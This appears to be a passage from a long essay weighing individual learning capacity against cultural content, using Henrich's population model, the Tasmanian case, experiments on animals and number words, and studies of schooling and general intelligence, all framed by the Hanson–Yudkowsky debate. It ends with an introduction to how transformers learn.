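Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes cumulative cultural evolution as a cycle. Each generation learns part of what the previous one knew, changes and filters it, and passes on a larger and more useful body of knowledge. Children and adults prefer to copy people who seem skilled or successful, and they also notice whom everyone else is watching. Most copies are slightly worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. If the next learners prefer the better ones, the improvement spreads.

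The ship's compass developed in such steps, according to Boyd and Richerson's *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*. Chinese diviners used polished spoons of magnetite, which turned on a smooth surface to line up with the earth's magnetic field. Chinese sailors later floated magnetised needles on water, then mounted the needle on a pin. Europeans added a card marked with 32 directions and fixed the instrument in front of the helmsman. Later makers replaced the iron nails in the compass box with brass screws and filled the compass with liquid to steady it.

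Pinker, by contrast, argues in a passage quoted by Boyd and Richerson that models of cultural transmission show how ideas become popular "but not where ideas come from". He thinks they come from the inventor's mind. Boyd and Richerson agree that innovations are not random like genetic mutations. They also accept that, in rare cases, one person contributes several major ideas, as John Harrison did during the 37 years he spent building a clock accurate enough for navigation at sea. But even Harrison started from the clockmaking of his time. The history of the compass shows that it developed in small steps, but it doesn't show how much reasoning each step took.

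Selection doesn't always find the best design. *What Makes Us Smart* gives the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, was cheaper and could travel further, and electric cars almost disappeared for a century before anyone had improved them enough to compete.

Useful practices can also survive without anyone knowing why they work. Traditional recipes in the Americas call for wood ash in maize dough. The ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin the body otherwise can't get from maize. The niacin prevents pellagra, a deadly disease. Henrich reports that when researchers asked cooks about the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom and not necessary. Maize reached Europe without this custom, and pellagra became common among poor people who lived on maize.

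### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Henrich's best-known evidence comes from expeditions. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men into the forest of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route. They were experienced outdoorsmen with ample supplies. They ignored advice from the Cuna, who lived there. Their fishhook broke, and they failed to make a working replacement or usable spears, fish traps or canoes. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and lived mainly on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died, and a British survey party with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the rest.

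In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich tells a similar story about Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in central Australia in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern whose spore cases contain an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but prepared it in ways that reduced the danger. The explorers ate large amounts without the full preparation and grew weaker. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

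Henrich also describes Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, whose 129 men all died after ice trapped their two ships near King William Island in 1846. Netsilik Inuit lived in the area. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel in the cold.

These cases show that intelligent, highly motivated adults cannot quickly replace a local body of knowledge. They are weaker evidence of how that knowledge arose, because the Cuna and the Netsilik had centuries to reason about their surroundings and Strain's men had only weeks. Famous disasters are also a selective sample, and Franklin's crew may have been too large for the island to feed, whatever its members knew. Amundsen's success supports both sides of the dispute, because he needed Netsilik knowledge but, as an adult from another continent, could absorb it within two winters.

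### Henrich's model of skill and population size

If most learners end up worse at a skill than the person they copied, the skill could decay until nobody has it. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) calculates how many learners a group needs to prevent this.

In his model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results vary. They follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. In this distribution the average result is 0.577β above the most common one, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the person copied. But that person was the best of N people, and the best of N is expected to be β ln N above the average. If z is the average skill of the group, its change from one generation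 to the next is therefore

Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill stays the same when the number of learners is

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

If α is seven times β, N* is about 616, and only about one copier in 1,100 surpasses the model. In a group of 616, at least one copier does so in about 43 percent of generations, and on average the gains just make up for the losses. A group of 100 would produce such a copier in only about 9 percent of generations, and its skill would decline.

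The next table shows how the result depends on the difficulty of the skill. The last two columns give the change in average skill per generation as a multiple of β.

| α/β | Learners needed (N*) | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,551 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

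If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 800, the easier skills would improve more slowly, but a skill with a ratio of 8 would go from improving slowly to declining. More variation among learners (a larger β) helps, because it raises the chance that somebody's mistake is an improvement.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. He estimated that 800 to 1,000 of them would have been learning a given skill, after leaving out children, older people and the sex that did not practise it. The Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, whereas people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

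Archaeologists have found traces of a decline at Rocky Cape. About 7,000 years ago, people there left three stone tools for every bone tool. Three thousand years later they left fifteen for every one, and bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer, which fits the prediction that easy skills can improve while hard ones decay. Henrich rejects the idea that the Tasmanians didn't need more equipment in their climate. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder climate, hunted similar animals, and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes.

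The anthropologist Dwight Read disagreed. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he argued that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their uses, and that skills more likely disappeared because people changed how they got their food. He also objected that the model conflicted with observations of hunter-gatherers. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), Henrich replied that he had been deliberately generous in assuming that everyone can find and copy the most skilled person on the island. If people can copy only the most skilled person nearby, each pool of learners is smaller and losses are more likely.

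Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made a more damaging objection in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder. If so, they lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich had suggested that some of the bone tools were used to make fitted winter clothing, a harder skill that may have disappeared with them. That would help his case, but the evidence for it is indirect.

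Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies seek out the best expert, since many studies find that children learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had already considered this in 2004. If learners copy the best person in a proportion p of cases and their parents in the rest, the formula becomes

Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same unless p is zero. This version assumes that children lose nothing when they copy their parents, which is optimistic.

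Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for complex toolkits, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two found that larger populations had more complex toolkits, as the theory predicts. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the negative studies used census figures, although the theory concerns the number of people who share information, and these people may be spread far beyond one group. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until someone measures those contacts. One of the critics, Mark Collard, had earlier reported, with Ruttle and colleagues, that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 groups of farmers and herders (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution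 in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013).

Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups kept or improved skills better. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found the reverse with 543 students who made paper planes. Students who saw one plane from the previous generation made planes that flew 1.21 metres further by the eighth generation, whereas those who saw two or four planes made almost no progress. These students had to study every plane and copied less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember. But the experiment is a poor test of a model about hundreds of people who can ignore bad examples, since each student saw at most four planes and could not ignore any of them.

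A group can probably lose skills when it loses contact with other groups, but nobody knows the threshold for any real skill. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate α and β by experiment. In *Reply to Henrich et al*, his critics said they had rejected only the recent use of population size to explain the archaeological record, not every role for it.

### Better wheels without better theories

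The maize recipes suggest that people can improve a technique without understanding it. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to turn, and an uneven balance can give it a quicker start, so the best design is a compromise.

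People took part in chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next person saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels became clearly faster along the chains. The researchers also showed each person pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. People late in a chain did no better at this than people at the start.

In other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered either the wheel's balance or the distance of the weights from the hub, but not both. People who inherited such a theory tended to explore only the factor it covered, and understood the other less well.

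François Osiurak and colleagues challenged the result in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheels got faster. They concluded that people's ability to reason about physical objects is important to technological progress. But the finding doesn't show which came first. Henrich points out that understanding often follows invention, as when people learned about thermodynamics from early steam engines. Someone who inherits a fast wheel has a better example to learn from, so better wheels could improve understanding as well as result from it.

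The small size of the task matters more than this disagreement. Each chain of participants had 25 attempts to adjust four weights on a wheel, and the wheel still rolled after almost any adjustment. Most random changes to a computer program break it, so programmers could hardly improve software in the same way. The experiment therefore supports the cultural-content reply better for bows and recipes than for mathematics and programming.

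### A notation that does part of the work

Long multiplication shows how cultural content can make a hard task easy for an ordinary learner. To multiply 47 by 36, a pupil works out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 3 = 141, writes the 141 one place to the left so that it stands for 1,410, and adds the two to get 1,692. The only products the pupil has to memorise are those of single digits. There are 36, leaving out 0 and 1 and counting 3 × 7 and 7 × 3 as one. The same steps work for numbers of any length.

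The method depends on *positional notation*, in which a digit's value depends on its place. The Roman numerals for the same two numbers, XLVII and XXXVI, don't line up in columns of tens and units. People who used such numerals often calculated with counters on a board and wrote down only the result. Babylonian scribes used a positional system based on 60 about 4,000 years ago. Indian mathematicians later developed the decimal system with a zero, scholars writing in Arabic spread it, and Fibonacci's *Liber Abaci* promoted it in Europe from 1202.

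A ten-year-old therefore benefits from some three thousand years of work by specialists without repeating any of it. In terms of Henrich's model, the notation reduces α, because a written procedure leaves learners less to guess. Learners can also write intermediate results on paper instead of remembering them. Schools reduce α further by giving every child a practised teacher. Programming languages work similarly, since one line of Python can replace many instructions that early programmers had to write.

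This is good evidence for the cultural-content reply, because what the child can do is a poor guide to how well the child could have reasoned unaided. But carrying out a procedure takes less ability than finding one, so the child's success doesn't explain how people came to invent the notation.

### What other animals accumulate

Two studies published in March 2024 weakened the claim, once accepted by many researchers, that only humans can learn from others what they could not have invented alone.

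Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues built a box that gave a bumblebee sugar water only if it pushed a blue tab aside and then pushed a red one. Bees without a demonstrator never solved it, even when their colony had access to the box for up to 24 days. The researchers taught some bees to demonstrate the solution by adding a temporary reward after the first step. Some of the bees that watched them learned both steps without ever getting the extra reward.

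Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and close the drawer. In three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees managed this. The researchers then trained one demonstrator in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill.

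Both studies show animals acquiring a skill that their group had failed to invent. But people had designed the solutions and trained the first performers, and no animal improved on what it learned. Homing pigeons, however, did improve on learned routes when Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, in a 2017 study, repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird in a pair with a newcomer. Over successive replacements, the routes home became more direct than those of single birds or fixed pairs.

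However, a route can't become shorter than a straight line. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that this kind of limit separates other species from us. Animals can accumulate improvements, but only within a narrow range, whereas people can keep extending theirs. Morgan and Feldman attribute this difference to people's ability to imagine and communicate an unlimited number of possibilities, including long plans that contain smaller ones.

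The archaeological record only partly fits the proposal that human culture is open-ended. Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast were cracking nuts with stones more than 4,000 years ago, much as they do now. But early humans also made similar hand axes for over a million years, so if their culture was open-ended, these tools don't show it. The proposal also partly supports the versatility argument. If human culture grows without limit because people can represent unlimited possibilities, then the general mechanism in step 4 is in the learner after all, and culture depends on it.

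### Cognitive gadgets

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that culture supplies many of the mechanisms of thought as well as facts and techniques. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that these mechanisms include imitation, language and the ability to work out what others believe, all of which children acquire from other people. She compares them to reading, which changes the brain and feels automatic but has to be learned. In her theory, genes provide a "starter kit" of a sociable temperament, attention to faces and voices, and unusually powerful versions of the learning and self-control found in other animals.

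Henrich disagrees with her on this point because he believes natural selection gave people special abilities for learning from others. Heyes's position is therefore a radical form of the cultural-content reply, but it also supports step 5 of the versatility argument, because genes need to specify much less if children build most of their thinking machinery from experience and instruction.

Imitation is her best test case. In a 1977 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore, newborns seemed to copy facial gestures, which suggested that imitation is innate. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks and found no sign that they imitated any of nine gestures, facial expressions and sounds. Meltzoff and others reanalysed the same data and reported that the babies did copy one gesture, sticking out the tongue. Even if they are right, copying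 one gesture does not show a general ability to imitate.

Nativists, who think that much of the mind's structure is innate, reply that learners supply more of the cultural content themselves than they receive from others. Boyd and Richerson describe an example from the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who worked among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon. Once Fang children hear that ghosts have minds, they don't need to be taught that ghosts see and want things. Boyer attributes these inferences to innate assumptions about minds, although children could also have learned the assumptions from the people around them.

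Nativists have better evidence from language. In 1998, Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander studied deaf children in the United States and Taiwan whose hearing parents had not taught them a sign language. The children made up their own gestures and combined them in consistent orders. The gesture systems in the two countries were more like each other than like the mothers' gestures, so copying can't explain the similarity. These systems were much simpler than a full language. A richer sign language developed in Nicaragua, where a new school brought deaf children together in the late 1970s, and the younger children who joined later added grammar that the older ones hadn't used.

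## What one person can do with and without cultural content

Researchers cannot raise a child in isolation to see what the child would work out alone. To separate what a learner brings from what others teach, they have instead compared toddlers with apes, adults who know many number words with adults who know few, and children who learned arithmetic in different places.

### Apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared two explanations of human intelligence. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, children too young for school should do better than apes on every kind of test. If people instead evolved special abilities for learning from and communicating with others, these children should be ahead only on social tests.

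The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68 | 68 | 59 |
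| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All social tests | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees had equal physical scores but differed widely on some tasks. Three quarters of the chimpanzees used a stick to pull in a reward, but fewer than a quarter of the children did. The children were better at using a rattling sound to work out which cup held a reward, with 85 percent correct against the chimpanzees' 61 percent. Herrmann and colleagues therefore mention another possibility, that people are special in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would be a broader advantage than a social one.

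The social average also depends heavily on one test, learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials but makes up a third of the score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 points to 20.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the groups differed in much more than species. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over. They took the tests in a laboratory with a parent beside them, while the apes took theirs in cages. The children were also all younger than the apes, the youngest of which were three. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* adds that researchers usually play with children before an experiment but seldom do so with apes.

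Herrmann and colleagues anticipated the objection that using human testers put the apes at a disadvantage. In earlier studies with the same social tasks, apes did about as well with a human partner as with one of their own species, and in these tests the children were shyer than the apes. This is a fair answer to the concern about nervousness, but it doesn't account for the children's two and a half years of practice with people.

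Practice seems to matter a lot. Leavens and colleagues cite an older study of whether children and apes could use a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. The apes did worse on average, but the two that had grown up among people, Chantek the orangutan and Erika the chimpanzee, did about as well as the children. In 2011, Jamie Russell and colleagues gave similar tests to a small group of apes raised in constant communication with people. These apes did better than apes from zoos and laboratories, especially at communicating, and scored much like Herrmann's toddlers. So upbringing probably explains at least part of the gap in the table.

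Many sanctuary apes have lost their mothers, but this is a less likely cause. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* found no difference on social tests between 14 orphans and 14 apes raised by their mothers, although the orphans did worse on physical tests.

Later results also cast doubt on how much the battery can measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 13 macaques and five baboons, whose scores were largely comparable with those of the great apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only on tests of space and tool use. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the tasks were meant to reveal human skills and may miss differences between other species, though monkeys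 and ravens may also be as clever as apes. If the tasks do miss such differences, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on the physical tests is weak evidence that their general intelligence is equal. The children in that comparison were also only two and a half, while the chimpanzees were ten on average.

The choice between social and general intelligence may be too simple. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with zoo-housed Bornean ones, which are more solitary in the wild. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The researchers argue that when evolution favours learning from others, it also improves learning alone. If the same happened in human ancestors, an adaptation for absorbing culture could have produced the general learner that step 4 of the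 versatility argument describes.

### Number without number words

People usually count to tell 99 objects from 100, because the approximate number sense can't distinguish them. Some Amazonian languages have few words for exact numbers, so studying their speakers can show how much the ability to distinguish exact quantities depends on number words.

The Pirahã of Brazil have three words for quantity, meaning roughly one, roughly two and many. In 2004, Peter Gordon reported that they could not reliably match the number of objects he laid out when there were more than three. Michael Frank and colleagues repeated the tests in 2008 and found that the Pirahã could match a visible row of objects well. They made mistakes when they had to build their own row at right angles to the first, or when the researchers hid the objects. Someone who can see both rows can place each object opposite another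 without knowing how many there are, but cannot do this when the first row is hidden.

The Mundurukú, also of Brazil, have expressions for numbers up to five but use them loosely. In 2004, Pierre Pica and colleagues found that Mundurukú speakers compared large clouds of dots about as well as French speakers did. They did much worse at exact subtraction when the starting number was above about four, even though the answer was never more than two.

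One weakness of these comparisons is that the Pirahã also do without money, units of measurement and ages in years, so they may have little interest in exact numbers, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words* explains. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided this problem by comparing people within one culture, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Their language can express large numbers, but some adults have learned only the start of the counting list. Of the 30 participants, half could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and the other half could count past 40.

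The researchers laid out a row of pebbles and asked each person to make another row with the same number. When the two rows were parallel, the high counters made no mistakes, while the low counters were right only 70 percent of the time with more than five pebbles. When the second row ran at right angles to the first, the low counters began to fail at between 7 and 11 pebbles and the high counters after 28. People switched from exact answers to estimates at or below the highest number they could count to.

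*Procedures and principles of number* supports this connection. Some Tsimane' who can count still don't grasp rules such as "a later number word means a larger quantity". The paper found that how high people could count predicted their understanding of these rules, while age and schooling did not reliably predict it.

da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly twenty number words. They handled exact numbers up to 20 about as well as 12 speakers of Portuguese. This fits the theory, but since none of the tests went beyond 20, it doesn't show what happens when the words run out.

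There is also evidence against the theory. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a study of Australian Aboriginal children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for large exact numbers. On tests that didn't require number words, these children did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne. They remembered how the objects were arranged, which the Melbourne children rarely did. Remembering the arrangement can replace counting with words if the set is small enough to picture.

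Edward Gibson, one of Pitt's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2022) that the symbols needn't be words and could be fingers. But people must know how to count with them. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues described four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language. These adults handled money, lived among people who counted, and held up fingers to show quantities, yet they could not reliably match sets of more than three objects.

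Educated people also estimate when they can't count. English speakers who had to keep repeating speech while looking at a set of objects made errors like those of the Pirahã. Number words therefore seem to be a tool people use at the moment they need it. When a set is too large to take in at a glance, people mostly need symbols for its number to get it exactly right, unless the objects stay in view or form a memorable pattern.

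This is some of the best evidence for the cultural-content reply, because counting seems so basic that few people would think somebody had to invent it.

### Arithmetic in the market

A child in an Indian market sells 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The customer owes 16 + 21 = 37 rupees, pays with a 200-rupee note and should get 163 back. For *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent researchers to make purchases like this one without identifying themselves.

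Researchers tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 pupils from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. Among the 201 children in the first study, in Kolkata, at least 95 percent got each of three sales right by their second try, mostly in their heads. On ordinary school problems, 54 percent of the same children could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32 percent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Most of them had stayed in school long enough to have had lessons in both.

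The table compares the two groups in Delhi. The school pupils sold goods in a pretend market.

| Task | Working children correct (%) | School pupils correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, pupils allowed paper and unlimited time | 96, 99, 97 | 63, 51, 69 |
| Sales in a later study, pupils timed and without paper | 85 | 10 |
| Shopping problem told as a story, no paper | 36 | 1 |
| Written division | 15 | 56 |
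| Spoken subtraction and division without a story | 45 | 59 |
| Five imagined purchases, paper allowed | 76 | 96 |

The pupils in the last row could solve problems about shopping if they had paper and enough time, so the setting was not the only cause of their difficulty. Their methods were very slow. Some worked out 24 × 8 by writing down 24 eight times and adding. Many working children instead broke problems into easier ones, for example by turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus another 43.

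Banerjee and colleagues checked several other explanations. Starting with market problems made the working children less stressed but no better at subtraction. Paying the children for correct answers had no clear effect on either group, and hints to round the numbers or imagine a sale didn't help much. Working children who still went to school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the shopping story.

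The study can't show how much of the difference the market caused, because nobody assigned children to markets at random. The pupils in the main comparison were also a full grade ahead on average. But selection doesn't explain why the same child could subtract 37 from 200 at a stall and then get a simpler subtraction wrong on paper.

This is awkward for the versatility argument, because if one general mechanism learned arithmetic as an abstract skill, the skill should work on paper as well as at the stall. These children seem to have learned procedures they could use only in situations like the ones where they learned them. On the other hand, Banerjee and colleagues think the working children discovered on the job the trick of breaking up numbers, since their lessons had not enabled them to use it. If so, ordinary children invented a piece of cultural content, although some may have picked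 it up from older sellers.

### Training the mind in general

Psychologists use the word *transfer* for an improvement on one task caused by training on another. It is "near" if the tasks are similar and "far" if they have little in common. Many parents and schools pay for chess or violin lessons in the hope of far transfer to children's mathematics.

In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of training in chess, music and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Children who had chess lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on school and cognitive tests than children who had none. But almost all the studies compared chess with ordinary lessons, not with another new activity, so excitement or extra attention could have produced the gain. In 2016, John Jerrim and colleagues reported a randomised trial with about 4,000 pupils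 in 100 English primary schools. A year after thirty hours of chess lessons, pupils were no better at mathematics than those who had not taken the lessons.

In 2020, Sala and Gobet combined 54 studies of nearly 7,000 children and found that, in well-designed studies, music lessons had an average effect of about zero on other abilities. In their analysis of working-memory training in children, scores rose by 0.46 standard deviations on other memory tasks, but by only 0.12 on tests of reasoning and school subjects.

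Programming may be a partial exception. In 2019, Ronny Scherer and colleagues combined studies of people who learned to program and found that they improved by 0.47 standard deviations on tasks other than programming, including mathematics and creative thinking. The gains were smaller in studies whose comparison group also received some training, so better experiments may find a smaller effect.

These results count against the idea that the mind has one general faculty that any hard mental exercise strengthens. They don't refute step 4, because a mechanism that can learn chess, the violin and algebra may still have to learn each of them from the beginning. Someone who becomes a chess expert has learned a large store of chess positions, which don't help with algebra.

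### A year of school

School raises scores on intelligence tests. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* summarises their result, based on more than 600,000 people, as a gain of about 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year of education.

The size of the gain depends on how researchers measure it. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* lists three averages, including 5.23 points from studies that compare children born just before and just after the school-entry cut-off, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. Studies of governments that made children stay in school longer give an average of 2.06 points. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes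 one such study from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different districts. Tests of more than 100,000 men at about 19 suggested a gain of 3.7 points per year of schooling.

The lowest average, 1.20, comes from studies that compare people who had the same early test score but then got different amounts of education. Even this may be too high, because no test is perfectly accurate. If two teenagers both score 100 and only one goes to university, that one was probably a little more able than the score suggested, and would have done better on a later test even without the extra education.

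It is less clear what the extra points consist of. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schools mainly teach knowledge and procedures, which can include strategies for tests of memory and reasoning. School's constant demands on memory might also strengthen it. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* used data on Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and more tests at about 70. The results fit better with schooling improving particular skills than with it raising a general ability.

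Unlike thirty hours of chess, a year of school therefore raises test scores, perhaps because it lasts much longer and teaches many things that the tests include. If the gains last, part of what psychologists measure as a person's ability is cultural content.

### Why abilities go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that look quite different. Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. In a typical set of tests, one statistical factor accounts for around 40 percent of the differences between people. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky cited this pattern as one reason to think that powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered.

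Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the correlation can arise in at least three other ways. One is *assortative mating*, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves. If people with a gift for words often marry people with a gift for numbers, their children will tend to inherit both, so the two gifts will go together even if they depend on different genes and different parts of the brain. Another is that abilities help one another, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook. The third is that brains differ in some general resource, perhaps chemical, that affects every part. A shortage of it would weaken every ability, even if each depended on a separate part of the brain.

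The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general factor. Suppose the mind has 100 independent, equally important processes, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will then share 36 processes on average, and the correlation between them will be 36/60, or 0.6, which is as high as many real correlations between tests.

A simpler reason why *g* is weak evidence for step 4 is that it describes differences between people, whereas step 4 is about the machinery they have in common. Hanson sees little reason to believe that people with high scores have a feature of brain design that others lack. If everybody had the same general learning mechanism, working equally well, it would contribute nothing to the differences that *g* describes.

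Studies of other animals, from insects to birds, have not settled whether a general ability exists. Researchers have often found that some individuals do better than others on several tasks. But *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* notes that few of these studies tested the same animals again, so a weak correlation between tasks might only mean that the tests were unreliable.

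### Capacity times content

Comparing different learners given similar content provides good evidence of what the individual contributes. Students with no experience of programming can read simple Python after one semester. No ape raised by people is known to have learned algebra, although several were patiently taught for years. Ai, a chimpanzee in Japan trained by Tetsuro Matsuzawa and his colleagues, learned to use the numerals from 0 to 9. She seems to have needed separate training for each new numeral, whereas children who understand the first three or four number words soon work out how the rest of the counting list works.

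Hanson argues that chimpanzees can't do even simple jobs in human society because most animals won't take orders, even when they are clever enough to understand them, and people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of species. Unwillingness may explain why nobody employs chimpanzees, but it doesn't apply to Ai, who worked willingly at her tasks for decades.

Content matters for apes too. Some apes have learned to make sharp stone flakes, but untrained chimpanzees in a later experiment did not. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* suggests that the most likely reasons for the difference are the successful apes' close contact with people and the demonstrations or training they received.

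The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan shows how much a learner can add to existing knowledge. As a teenager in southern India, he studied a British book that listed about 5,000 results, mostly with little or no proof. He worked out many of the proofs himself and later discovered theorems that were new to the leading mathematicians in Europe. Other students used the same book without doing anything similar, but Ramanujan would have achieved much less if he had first had to invent numerals.

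A rough way to describe these cases is

skill = capacity × content

where capacity is how well a learner can absorb and use content. Give both a value of 10, so that the skill is 100. Taking away nine tenths of the content reduces the skill to 10, which suggests that content explains 90 percent of it. Taking away nine tenths of the capacity instead has exactly the same effect, which suggests that capacity explains 90 percent. The two shares add up to 180 percent, so they can't be shares of one total.

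Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, report a result that seems to contradict this formula. They studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling raised their test scores considerably. If capacity multiplies content, children with a higher polygenic score for cognitive ability should have gained more from schooling than others, but they did not. However, the expected difference is small among children who all go to school. A child with 10 percent more capacity and 10 percent more content than average would have 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the average skill, whereas adding the two advantages gives 1.20. This gap would be hard to detect, especially because a polygenic score is only a crude measure of capacity. The formula matters most in extreme cases, such as an ape with a teacher or an adult without number words.

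The division between capacity and content is still only an approximation, because each adds to the other. Number words and schooling improve people's ability to learn more, and people with enough capacity add to the content. Hanson can point to the first effect and Yudkowsky to the second without either being wrong.

Whether capacity or content explains a difference in skill depends on which learners are compared. The difference between Tsimane' who can count to 10 and those who can count to 50 is probably mostly due to content, while the difference between Ai and a child learning the same numerals is mostly due to capacity. Whether capacity or content explains algebra has no single answer unless particular learners are being compared.

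## What artificial learners show

AI researchers can vary both a learner's design and the material it learns from, which nobody can do freely with people. If a learner with little specialised design masters algebra and Python, then these skills can be mastered without much specialised design, whatever the human brain is like. If it succeeds only after learning from what people have written about these subjects, that also supports the cultural-content reply.

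### One design for many kinds of data

Most leading AI systems are *transformers*, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for translating languages. A transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens, which in text are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. In each layer, the network updates every token's list with information from other tokens, weighted by a learned measure of relevance. After many layers, it gives a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the network's connection strengths so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

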